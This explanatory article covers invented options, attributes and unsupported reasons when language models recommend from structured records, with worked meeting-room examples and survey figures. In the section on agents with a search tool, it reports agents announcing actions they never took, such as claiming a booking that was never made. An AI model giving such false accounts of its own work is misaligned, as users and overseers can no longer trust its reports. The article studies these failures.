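# Invented facts and unsupported reasons when language models recommend options from structured data

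## The task, the records and the kinds of error

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. People increasingly ask such models to recommend something from structured data, such as a meeting room from a booking system or a flight from a timetable. The user describes the need in ordinary words, and the model returns a choice, usually with a reason. In Microsoft's Outlook calendar, for example, an assistant named Copilot checks the calendars of all attendees and recommends a time that suits them. According to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Scheduling with Copilot* (2025), the same chat can also book the room and send the invitations.

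The *records* are the structured data that the recommendation must be based on, such as tables, calendars, catalogs or database search results. Records of meeting rooms might include each room's floor, capacity and video equipment, which are among the filters in Microsoft's room finder. An *option* is an item the model could recommend, such as a particular room at a particular time.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, describes the main ways that records reach the model. Some systems write the candidate items into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Tables must first be converted into a line of text, which is called linearization. Other systems run the model as an agent, which calls search functions and other tools over several steps and reads only what they return. A model with no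 access to the records can still answer from what it learned in training. Error rates depend on whether the model sees the records.

### From request to recommendation

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) divides product advice into stages that also apply easily to rooms and flights. The model extracts facts from the request and adds beliefs, some of which follow from the request and some of which are assumptions. From these it forms *hard constraints*, which an option must meet to be acceptable, and preferences, which make one acceptable option better than another. It then lists candidates, discards those that fail a constraint, ranks the rest and picks one.

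Hallak and colleagues use the example of a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000 and would like low running costs. Recommending a five-seat car would be a clear error, whereas choosing one suitable minivan over another may be a reasonable trade-off. They list 19 ways the process can fail, many of which occur before the model evaluates any cars. A model may correctly note that the user needs six seats but then set the constraint to five. It may also read that winters are harsh and treat all-wheel drive as a requirement, though the user never asked for it.

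A smaller example makes every step checkable. Someone asks for a room for 7 people with video, on floor 2, for 60 minutes between 10:00 and 12:00. The records hold four rooms:

| Room | Seats | Floor | Video | Existing booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 6 | 2 | yes | 9:00–10:30 |
| Delta | 10 | 5 | no | none |
| Elm | 8 | 2 | yes | 11:30–12:30 |
| Fir | 12 | 2 | yes | 10:00–11:00 |

Cedar is too small. Delta is free all morning but is on the wrong floor and has no video. Elm is large enough, and the meeting can start there at any time from 10:00 to 10:30, since it must end by the 11:30 booking. Fir becomes free at 11:00, and the one-hour meeting must start then to end by 12:00. The request doesn't rank the two rooms, so a model can correctly choose either at these times. A model that turned "7 people" into "at least 6 seats" would wrongly accept Cedar from 10:30.

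Recommendations often can't be checked with such certainty. When Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations against stated requirements for drivetrain or transmission, they found support for 356 and confirmed a conflict in 34. The other 2,739 were either unresolved or classified separately, often because the answer did not identify the exact version of the car or because reliable data on it did not exist. Under their framework, a missing fact makes a check impossible and does not count against the model. The 34 conflicts are therefore a minimum and do not imply an error rate of about 1%.

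### Why fluent text need not match a table

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the text so far. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026) that the basic model has no mechanism for checking the result against reality, so accurate and invented statements are equally fluent. For example, a model recommending a meeting room may write "It has a whiteboard" because that is a likely description of a meeting room, even if no row of the data lists a whiteboard.

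In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain statistically why training a model to predict the next word teaches it recurring patterns such as grammar very well but leaves unavoidable errors on facts that the training text doesn't repeat. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In their standard example, if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Tomorrow's room bookings are a more extreme case because they appear in no training text, so the model has to take them from the records or guess.

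A model could also decline to answer, but the usual way of scoring models discourages that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models, both since superseded, on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone puts the older model first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Access to the records removes much of the need to guess, but a model that retrieves a source can still misread it, as Sharpton and colleagues point out.

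### One bad answer, taken apart

Suppose the model replies to the room request: "Elm at 11:00; it has a whiteboard and is the only floor-2 room with video." To judge this answer, we need a rule for what counts as true. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators should state three things: the reference world that fixes the facts, the part of it that the model can see, and the policy for settling conflicts between sources. They can then label each claim in the answer true, false or unknown. For the room request, the reference world is the booking table, and the policy is that the table overrides anything the model remembers about offices in general.

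The first error is in the recommendation itself. Elm meets the requirements for seats, floor and video, but the meeting would run from 11:00 to 12:00, and someone else has the room from 11:30. This is a *broken constraint*. The model may have misread the booking, or it may have read it correctly and then failed to apply it; we can't tell which from the answer alone. Liu and colleagues would call the first a hallucination, an incorrect belief about the state of the world, and the second a planning error, a wrong action based on correct beliefs. Either way, the people in the meeting would have to leave halfway through, so it makes sense to name the error by its outcome.

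The whiteboard is an *invented detail*, an option or attribute that the model states but the records do not contain. The statement is also an *unsupported claim*, because the table has no column for whiteboards that could confirm or refute it. Elm may well have a whiteboard, but the model couldn't have known that from the table.

If the table lists every room in the building and the model had instead offered an invented room, such as "Birch at 10:00", the claim that Birch exists would be false. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption of completeness in an example where an agent tries to click Submit on a web page that has only Confirm and Cancel buttons. Because the page code lists every button, the claim that a Submit button exists is false, not merely unknown. Whether an invention is false or only unsupported therefore depends on what the records are meant to list completely.

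The remaining claim, "the only floor-2 room with video", is a *contradicted claim*, a statement that the records show to be false. Cedar and Fir are both on floor 2 and both have video. A true claim would have been that Elm is the only suitable room at 10:00. A user who believes the false one will not ask about Fir, the one room that meets the whole request at 11:00.

The claim might be false even if it matches everything the model saw. If an agent's search returned only Elm, the agent might call it "the only floor-2 room with video" when the building has others. *Sentry* (2026), a paper on how agents can recover from failures, includes the lesson that a shopping agent should not claim that no matching item exists after checking one irrelevant page of results. Claims should be compared with the full records, so a false claim still counts as an error when the model saw only some of them.

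Mistakes can also start with the user. Someone may write "since Cedar seats eight, book it for us" when the table shows that it doesn't, or ask for "the room with the good acoustics" when the table has no information about acoustics. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models challenge false premises in requests for recommendations, makes the same distinction. It has one category for premises that visible catalog facts contradict and another for premises about attributes that the catalog does not record.

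No single kind of error dominates the available counts, so the distinctions matter. *Shopping Companion* (2026) uses a language model to assign causes to 69 failed GPT-5 shopping runs. In 27 (39.1%), the agent asserted product features it had not confirmed, typically by inferring them from the product's title. In another 11, it broke a constraint by combining products from different shops in violation of a voucher's terms, and in 7 it made up a user preference. *CARTBench* (2026), which grades shopping advice against written criteria, finds that unsupported product claims and unjustified suitability account for most failures of its core criteria. Unjustified suitability means that the model starts from a stated attribute and promises that the product will suit this particular user. In the room example, the model would make this error if it correctly reported "8 seats" but then promised, without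 support, that "your team will be comfortable".

### The trouble with "hallucination"

Most of these errors are usually called "hallucinations", a term that has become too broad to be of much use. In *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield, who finds the term "nearly worthless". Caulfield complains that it first described models making things up out of nothing, but people then began applying it to any error or imperfect summary.

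Researchers have used "hallucination" in several senses. Liu and colleagues trace the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarization, where it meant content that the source did not support, and then to any fluent falsehood. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that research should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so.

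The number of hallucinations in an answer depends on the definition used. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which the source cannot verify, and adds a third class for output that violates the user's instructions. Under this scheme, the bad answer about Elm contains three hallucinations. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, only false claims count, so the whiteboard is excluded because its status is unknown, and the 11:00 slot counts only if one reads the recommendation as a claim that Elm is free. The same sentence can therefore contain one, two or three hallucinations, and benchmarks built on different definitions will not agree, a problem that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also raises. The narrower terms avoid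 this problem. They also point towards different remedies, since a program can check a time slot against a calendar but cannot check for a whiteboard when the table has no column for it.

None of these terms covers records that are themselves wrong. In December 2024 Willison described a Google AI summary that announced a nonexistent sequel to the film *Encanto*, based on a wiki of fan-made ideas. Some readers objected that this was not a hallucination, because the model had summarized its source correctly. Willison agreed about the model but still faulted the overall system for making false statements about the world. Similarly, if a colleague has moved into Elm without booking it, a model that reports the room as free gives an answer that matches the records but is false.

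### Grounded reasons and faithful reasons

A correct choice can come with a bad reason. In the answer "Elm at 10:00, because Fir is booked all morning," the choice meets every constraint, but the reason is false because Fir is free from 11:00. Checking only the room and time would not catch this error, and a user who would have preferred the later slot would not learn from the answer that Fir was available then.

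In a pilot for *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), three models each chose between candidates with short written profiles and gave reasons for rejecting the others. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model wrongly said that something was missing from the profile.

A *grounded reason* is one whose factual claims the records confirm. "Elm at 10:00, because Fir has a booking until 11:00" is grounded, but it may have played no part in the choice. The model may have taken the first suitable row in the table and added the explanation afterwards. Order can affect a model's choice. When Hallak and colleagues showed the small model Llama-8B pairs of cars in both orders, it picked whichever car came first in 94 of 367 trials. A *faithful reason* names what determined the model's choice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied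 Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, since a fluent, persuasive explanation can still fail to describe the computation that produced the output.

A stated reason can also be false and still accurately explain the choice. If the model chose Elm because it misread Fir's row, "Fir is booked all morning" is a reason of this kind. A developer would want to know this, because the fault to fix is then in how the model reads the table.

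The vocabulary can confuse readers who go on to the literature, because many papers on hallucination, including the 2025 survey, use "faithful" for output that stays true to its input. This is close to what "grounded" means when applied to a reason.

Anyone with the table can test whether a reason is grounded. Faithfulness is harder to test because the model's decision process can't be observed directly. According to the practical standard in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model does when the input changes slightly. For the room request, one could move Fir's booking to the afternoon, leave the rest of the table alone and ask again. Someone who believed the model's explanation would expect Fir to have a better chance. If the model still recommends Elm at 10:00 just as often over many repetitions, Fir's booking probably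 didn't determine its choice. A single repetition would show little, since Elm at 10:00 is still a good answer.

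## Options and details that do not exist in the records

If a model offers "Birch at 10:00" in a building that has no Birch room, the user will find out when the booking fails. An invented attribute, such as a whiteboard in the Elm room, is harder to notice because the room is real. Published rates for such inventions range from well under 1% to above 60%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the information available to the model when it answered.

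### How a model comes to name a missing item

Models learn recurring patterns more reliably than rare facts, so a model that hasn't learned an item's exact name can still write a plausible one.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked models and agents to recommend "skills", small downloadable instruction files that each teach an AI agent one task. They looked up every recommended name in public registries and on the code-sharing site GitHub. One real skill is named retellai-common-errors. When the researchers described it to the model GLM-4.5 at several randomness settings, the model gave four sensible names for it (retellai-troubleshooting, retellai-troubleshooter, fix-retell-ai and retellai-debug) but never the real one. In other cases, models recommended the name of a familiar program, such as visual-studio-code, though nobody had published a skill under that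 name.

Models make similar errors with product and place names. According to *Beyond Utility* (2024), a test of language models as recommenders, common errors include dropping part of a title, running several titles together and misstating a detail such as a product's capacity. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) lists "BistroChili's" among the businesses that a recommender made up.

Models are more likely to make errors about obscure items for the same reason. A toy's full product title may appear on only one retail page, or on none. The model can then reproduce the brand and the usual word order of such titles but has to guess the rest.

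How much a model has to guess depends on whether it answers from memory, sees a list of candidates in its prompt, or queries a database through a search tool. The *out-of-catalog rate* is the share of recommended items that match no entry in the catalog. It applies to all three settings, but researchers have measured it mostly for models that answer from memory.

### Answering from memory

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested four models on three public catalogs: 62,423 films from MovieLens, 150,346 local businesses from Yelp and 890,874 toys and games from Amazon. For each catalog Ravikumar picked 300 users with at least 30 past choices. Each model received a user's 30 most recent choices and had to recommend ten items, without seeing the catalog. After failed responses dropped out, each pairing of model and catalog had 295 to 300 users and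 close to 3,000 recommendations. The out-of-catalog rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0 | 11.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.6 | 12.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7 | 38.7 | 61.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 50.6 |

How often a model recommends items that don't exist in the catalog depends far more on the catalog than on the model. About one in 80 of the films Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended were not in the catalog, compared with about half of the toys. Ravikumar hypothesizes that the models memorized film titles, which appear all over the web, while most toy listings rarely appear outside shops. A bigger model did not help, since GPT-OSS, which Ravikumar describes as the largest of the four, had the highest rate on every catalog. Ravikumar warns against ranking the models on the smaller differences, because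 the method for deciding what counts as a match also makes errors.

Obscurity also mattered within the toy catalog. Ravikumar split users by the popularity of a toy they had chosen, which the test held back. When that toy was popular, 52.1% of Mistral's suggestions were in the catalog, compared with 28.2% when it was obscure. For Claude, the share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%.

An out-of-catalog item may still be real. The Amazon data date from 2023, so a toy released later would count as out-of-catalog. This hardly matters to someone who wants to buy from this particular shop, but it means that "half the toys were invented" would be an overstatement. The low out-of-catalog rates for films also need careful interpretation, because a catalog of 62,000 films includes almost any well-known one, and a model can score well without knowing the catalog. Recommending from the eight films showing at a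 cinema tonight would be a much harder test.

Newer models still have this problem. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download by name. Five models available in 2026 invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier experiment, had invented 3.59%.

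### Deciding whether an item is in the catalog

A program can easily check whether "Elm" is in a table of four rooms. Product and film titles are harder to check because the same item can have several names. When Ravikumar accepted only exact matches, after normalizing accents and similar differences, the check matched 49.6% of the items that a human annotator had confirmed as present.

The usual remedy is fuzzy matching, which accepts titles that are similar enough. One common rule compares the sets of words in two titles and gives a perfect score whenever one set contains the other. A catalog entry reading "Wooden Train" would match an invented "Wooden Train Set with Magnetic Crane and Tunnel". In a catalog of almost 900,000 toys, nearly any invented title will match some short entry. On the Amazon items that Ravikumar used for validation, this rule matched 93.8% of the recommendations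 to catalog entries, whereas the human annotator matched only 48.9%.

A stricter rule that accounts for title length makes the opposite mistake of rejecting films that are in the records. It rejects *Se7en*, for example, because MovieLens lists the film as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

Ravikumar eventually used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. For each recommended title, Ravikumar gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight similar catalog entries and asked which, if any, was the same item. Ravikumar compared six methods with 201 human judgments and chose the judge because its overall in-catalog rate was only 4 percentage points below the annotator's. The common fuzzy rule's rate was 14 points above the annotator's, even when the rule was limited to the same eight entries.

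F1, the usual accuracy score, would have been a poor guide here. It combines the share of accepted matches that are right with the share of true matches that the method finds. A method that labels every item as in the catalog would report an out-of-catalog rate of zero, yet it scores 0.782, higher than one of the real methods.

The judge is accurate enough to estimate an overall rate, but its individual verdicts are unreliable. On Amazon it disagreed with the annotator on 21.8% of the items, and its overall rate was close to the annotator's only because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Because all the human labels come from one person and the sample was small, Ravikumar also gives ranges anchored to those labels, pooled across the four models: 41.5–60.7% for Amazon, 8.4–17.0% for Yelp and 0.6–7.2% for MovieLens. The ranges for films and toys are still far apart. An out-of-catalog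 rate is hard to interpret if the study doesn't describe its matching method.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A system could filter out invented items if the model could tell them from real ones. Ravikumar had each model rate its confidence in every recommendation from 0 to 100. Across pairings of model and catalog, average confidence ranged from 67 to 86, while the share of items actually in the catalog ranged from 39% to 99%. Each model's average confidence changed little between catalogs, staying near 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, where their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 24 to 43 points.

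Ravikumar then tried to filter recommendations by these confidence numbers. Using a separate group of 100 users per catalog, Ravikumar found the confidence level that 95% of the genuine catalog items reached, discarded every recommendation below it, and repeated this for 90%, 85% and 80%. Over the 48 combinations of model, catalog and cutoff, the out-of-catalog rate never fell by more than 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 cases it rose. For Mistral on toys, the strictest cutoff raised the rate from 49.3% to 50.0%. The models gave items outside the catalog about the same confidence as items in it, so the filter discarded both at similar rates.

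The likely reason, Ravikumar suggests, is that a model's confidence rating reflects how well the suggestion suits the user rather than whether the catalog contains it. Explicitly mentioning the catalog in the prompt had mixed effects on Yelp. Llama's out-of-catalog rate dropped from 12.9% to 1.5%, but the new wording also changed which businesses it named, so its confidence ratings may not have contributed to the drop. Claude's average confidence fell from 67 to 53 even though more of the businesses it named were in the catalog.

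Asking models directly whether something exists works no better. Yuan and colleagues gave seven models a mix of real and invented skill names and asked whether each skill existed. When the invented names came from the model being tested, the models answered no for about 91% of all the names and yes for only 10% of the real ones. Their accuracy, averaged over real and invented names, was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

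Asking the same question again does not reliably expose an invented name, because the model may repeat it. Over ten runs of the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most frequent invented name 7.8 times on average. A user who got the invented name "Birch" twice might reasonably but wrongly take the repetition as confirmation.

### When the answer is a number

Some systems have the model return an item's ID number instead of its name. *SRBench* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models this way on films, beauty products and Yelp businesses. The prompt gave the numbers and descriptions of items from the user's history and asked for the numbers of the items the user would choose next. It included the highest valid number but not the catalog.

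Most models rarely gave a number that belonged to no item. Li and colleagues report 48 rates for this error, and 36 are below 1%. The two highest are 17.52%, for Claude Sonnet 4 on Yelp, and 16.58%, for GLM-3-turbo on beauty products. The paper's text links both to short histories, but its table supports this only for GLM-3-turbo, which had seen the user's five latest items. GLM-3-turbo's rate with the full history was already 10.88%. Claude's 17.52% came with full histories, and its rate with only five items was 0.06%. Llama-3.2's rate on beauty products rose from 0.03% with the full history to 7.44% with five items. History length had no consistent effect in these figures.

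The low rates show only that the models usually kept to the permitted numbers, because this test counts any guess within the stated range as valid. If the prompt says that a building's four rooms are numbered 1 to 4, a model can answer "3" without seeing a single record and still name a real room, but that room may be the one without video. A system can also prevent answers outside the range by restricting the output to valid identifiers.

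### A candidate list in the prompt

Rates of invented names in memory-only tests do not apply to systems that show the model the records. The clearest evidence comes from a study by Yuan and colleagues, which ran the same models with and without a list. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered 2,000 requests for a skill. Without a list, an average of 40.8% of the distinct names they recommended did not exist. Yuan and colleagues then searched an index of real skills for the ten closest to each request, put those names in the prompt and told the model to choose only from them. The average fell to 3.2%, with individual models ranging from 0.6% to 10.0%.

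The models may have chosen names outside the list of ten more than 3.2% of the time, because a name that was not on the list but existed elsewhere would count as real. In a booking system, recommending a real option that was not on the list, such as a room in another building, would still be an error.

A model has to construct a name if it has no real one to copy. When it is given the list of options, most of the errors it can still make are copying errors. *Beyond Utility* tested this directly by having models from 2024 or earlier rank 20 candidates for a user. GPT-4o produced titles that matched no real item in 0.3% to 0.5% of cases, depending on the catalog. Most of the other rates were below 5%, but the small model Mistral 7B reached 23% on beauty products. Even when a cut or merged title evidently came from the list, it can be hard to work out which item it refers to.

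Newer measurements of this kind are scarce. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) reports that models told to answer with a single choice gave invalid responses in at most 5% of cases. This figure covers choices that were not on the list, but it may also include replies in the wrong form.

Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with lists of film titles. They gave no credit for titles outside the list, but did not report how often models recommended them. They ask future researchers to state how they score such titles. None of these studies provides a clear rate of off-list recommendations for a leading 2026 model, though the older results suggest that it would be low for a short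 list.

The right option may also be missing from the list. On the film conversations that Kapetanovic and colleagues used, the shortlist of 250 titles contained on average only 28.8% of the films that users had accepted. On a ranking measure from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.29 from memory, 0.15 with the shortlist and 0.26 with all 6,924 titles in the prompt. The memory test used different scoring rules, so its score is only roughly comparable with the other two. In the skill recommendations, users usually did not get what they needed even when the models invented fewer names. The best-protected system that Yuan and colleagues tested named the correct skill only about one time in six, and with the list in the prompt the models still returned no name for 68% of the requests.

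### A database behind a search tool

A search tool prevents invented options only if it searches the records that list the real ones. In the main experiment of Yuan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had web search and instructions to verify each name, yet 49.4% of the distinct skill names it recommended did not exist. A web search for a phrase like "file-system-operations" returns many pages because the phrase describes a common task, but those pages may not show that anyone has published a skill under that name.

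In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) tested eight mid-sized open-weight models as agents in an artificial shop with 10,000 products. The agents could search the shop's database, and each model handled 160 conversations with simulated customers. The researchers split the agents' messages into individual claims. A program checked claims about prices, stock and totals against the database and the shopping cart, and compared every action an agent announced with the log of what it had done. A language model compared the agents' product descriptions with the matching catalog entries.

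Depending on the agent, between 1.1% and 4.5% of numerical claims were wrong. Unsupported claims about product attributes were more common. Six agents made them in 5.0% to 6.3% of cases, but GPT-OSS 20B did so in 23.6% and Qwen3 30B in 25.2%, even though neither had an unusual error rate on numbers. One possible explanation is that a price is a single field to copy, whereas with a description the model may add what such products usually have. The invented whiteboard in Elm is an error of this kind, and access to the booking table might not have prevented it.

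Between 5.0% and 15.8% of the claims about actions had no matching action in the log. An office equivalent would be the message "I've booked Elm for you" when the room exists and may be free at that time, but no booking was made.

The figures for attributes depend on the grading model, which the researchers did not test against human judgments. A second model that regraded 300 conversations from two of the agents was somewhat harsher. The shop was also easier than a real one because it stocked every product that a customer wanted. We therefore learn little about what an agent does when no suitable product exists, which may be when it is most likely to invent one.

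Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde graded invented products as unsupported attribute claims, so their study gives no separate rate for how often agents with a database recommend products that aren't in it. *RecRM-Bench* (2026) also combines the two, using "item hallucination" for both nonexistent shops or products and real ones with false attributes. The 33% it reports for this category is the share of examples in a dataset for training other systems, not an error rate.

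### Invented details about the user

A recommendation also depends on the system's information about the user. Agents sometimes make up a preference, as they did in the failed shopping runs in the previous section. Some recommenders have a language model write a full profile of each user, then use it to make later recommendations.

Park and colleagues checked such profiles for 5,400 MovieLens users whose age, gender and occupation are on record. GPT-4o inferred these attributes from the users' film histories, and its answers disagreed with the records for 93.16% of occupations, 73.68% of ages and 25.35% of genders. It labelled many users "film critic", an occupation that does not occur in the data. When the researchers repeated the request, the model gave a different age for about 21% of the users.

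Nobody could reliably infer a stranger's job from a list of films, so the high error rate is unsurprising, but the model should not have filled in the field. In a simulation that fed recommendations back into the training data over five rounds, the error rate for occupations stayed above 93%. Park and colleagues also tested a recommender built on OPT-6.7B, a small and old model. The recommender named nonexistent items in 4.07% of its film recommendations, 7.40% of book recommendations and 13.14% of Yelp recommendations.

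Invented details about users are harder to catch than invented items. Once an invented detail such as "film critic" is stored in a user's profile, it looks like any other record, and a program that checks later recommendations against the profile will find that they match.

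## Misread tables and answers from memory

A model with the whole booking table in its prompt can still report that Elm seats 12 when that is Fir's capacity. Such errors have two main causes. The model may read the wrong cell, because writing a table out as text makes it less clear which values belong together. It may also answer from its training instead of the table, especially when the table contradicts a well-known fact.

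### From a grid to a line of text

A program usually linearizes a table row by row. Without the bookings, the room table then looks like this:

```
Room,Seats,Floor,Video
Cedar,6,2,yes
Delta,10,5,no
Elm,8,2,yes
Fir,12,2,yes
```

Someone looking for Elm's floor on a grid can follow the Floor column down to Elm's row. The text has no columns to follow, so a model has to match the 2 in "Elm,8,2,yes" to "Floor" in the first line by position, since both come third. This is easy here, but in a hotel table with 40 columns and 200 rows, the model may have to match the 27th value of a line to a header thousands of words earlier.

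A program can also write the table column by column:

```
Room: Cedar, Delta, Elm, Fir
Seats: 6, 10, 8, 12
Floor: 2, 5, 2, 2
Video: yes, no, yes, yes
```

Every value is now on the same line as its header, but Elm's details are spread over four lines, connected only by being in the third position on each.

Links between tables have the same problem. A booking system usually stores rooms and bookings separately and connects them with a key, such as an ID:

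```
Rooms
ID,Room,Seats,Floor,Video
R3,Elm,8,2,yes
R4,Fir,12,2,yes

Bookings
ID,Start,End
R3,11:30,12:30
R4,10:00,11:00
```

A database uses the key R3 to look up Elm's booking directly. In the prompt, R3 is a short string that appears in two places, and the model has to connect them across all the text in between.

Spreadsheets lose even more when converted to comma-separated text. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common conversion program drops colors, bold type, borders and the extent of merged cells. A merged cell keeps its value only in the top left corner, and the rest comes out empty. If a calendar used one merged cell to mark a meeting from 10:00 to 12:00, every half hour of the meeting after the first would look free, and this error would be in the text before the model read it.

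### Looking up one value

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order in which a table is written out affects accuracy. They filled tables with 256 random values, wrote out each table both row by row and column by column, and asked three very small models for a single value. For tall tables (64 rows and 4 columns), the models were 42.3 to 54.0 percentage points more accurate when the text went row by row. For wide tables (4 rows and 64 columns), they were 35.0 to 59.0 points more accurate when it went column by column.

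Most wrong answers were real values from elsewhere in the table. With wide tables written row by row, Qwen Coder 3B answered from the correct row in 69.0% of cases but from the correct column in only 4.0%. With tall tables written column by column, it answered from the correct column in 77.0% and from the correct row in 7.0%. In a wide hotel table written row by row, for example, the model might give the right hotel's weekend price as its weekday price.

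Real tables are probably easier than these random ones, since a model that needs a floor number is unlikely to answer "yes". Wide tables also aren't hard for every model. In one test from *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model had to find the column that contained the answer among up to 60 others and copy the answer. It was almost perfect at most table widths, although it also had example rows with the answers filled in to learn from.

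The table format seems to matter less than the distances. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) gave five large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 1,089 artificial tables in several formats. Under strict text matching, average accuracy was 81.2% with HTML, 81.0% with Markdown and 80.8% with comma-separated values. It fell to 77.7% with LaTeX, partly because the models gave more answers that the grading program could not interpret. Accuracy also dropped when tables contained merged cells, and dropped further when they had several levels of headers.

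The first three formats may have nearly tied partly because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write questions and answers, then kept only the questions to which two small models gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini. This probably removed many hard questions. On real tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports, average accuracy was below 30%, and the ranking of the formats changed.

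### Joins, filters and sorting

A recommendation usually takes more than one lookup. Answering "How many seats does Elm have?" takes one cell. "Is Elm free at 11:00?" needs a join, which means following R3 from one table to the other. "Which rooms on floor 2 are free, smallest first?" also needs a filter and a sort, so the model must check every room, keep track of which ones pass and put them in order.

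Small error rates add up when a model filters a table. If a model judged each row correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 50 rows of a table right only about 61% of the time. The user would have trouble noticing an error, because a list with one hotel missing looks complete.

Ravnik and colleagues, most of whom work for the Swiss company Qubera, put about 500 questions to each of ten model configurations. The questions concerned 24 spreadsheets with artificial values and layouts modeled on real investment funds. The three best configurations were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the last two with extended reasoning, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before answering. Accuracy, in percent, varied widely by operation:

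| Operation | All ten | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| Listing one fund's companies | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| Filtering | 70.9 | 84.1 |
| Sorting | 37.5 | 79.2 |
| Counting | 41.7 | 66.7 |

The sorting figures are hard to interpret. The automatic grading rules ignored the order of lists, so a wrongly sorted list could pass unless the language models that graded unclear cases caught the error. The sorting question also asked for every company in the file, while the listing question covered only the newest fund, so some answers that failed on sorting may have left out companies. The rules also accepted numbers within 5% of the correct value, which would be too lenient for a hotel price near the user's budget.

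Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude's from 66.7% to 80.2%, but large files remained difficult. The ten configurations averaged 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which had 152 companies. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Claude scored only 55% on the largest file, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%.

The position of a row can affect whether a model notices it. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find every row with a faulty entry that could change the answer to a question, and varied where those rows appeared. GPT-5 Mini found them all in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top of the table and 60.6% when they were near the end. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 also did better when the rows were near the end, each by almost 12 points.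 Spreading the rows out instead of keeping them together lowered the three models' success rates by 7.9 to 16.2 points.

Finding faulty rows is a different task from finding suitable hotels, but both require the model to check the whole table. A hotel's position in the table may therefore affect whether the model considers it.

One way to avoid long lists is to show the model one row per prompt. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026) compares this with putting all rows in one prompt, and finds that one row at a time works well across the models it covers. GPT-5 benefited more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 from getting all the rows at once. The paper hypothesizes that GPT-5 handles long prompts better.

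Many catalogs also contain free text, such as hotel descriptions. *RUST-BENCH* (Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tables of research grants and basketball games that mix ordinary fields with long passages of text. The tables average 45 rows and about 23,000 tokens, and most questions require several steps. The best model, Qwen's QwQ, answered 54.1% of the grant questions and 55.7% of the basketball questions correctly. The test included no leading models from 2026, so current error rates may be much lower.

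### The same data in another layout

A model that understands a table should give the same answer when someone rearranges it without changing its meaning. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models that could write and run code. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed the layout of the data and asked again. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 9.10%. GPT-5.5 failed in 13.23% of cases and the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B in 36.99%. These rates count every new error, including any the model would have made if asked the original question again.

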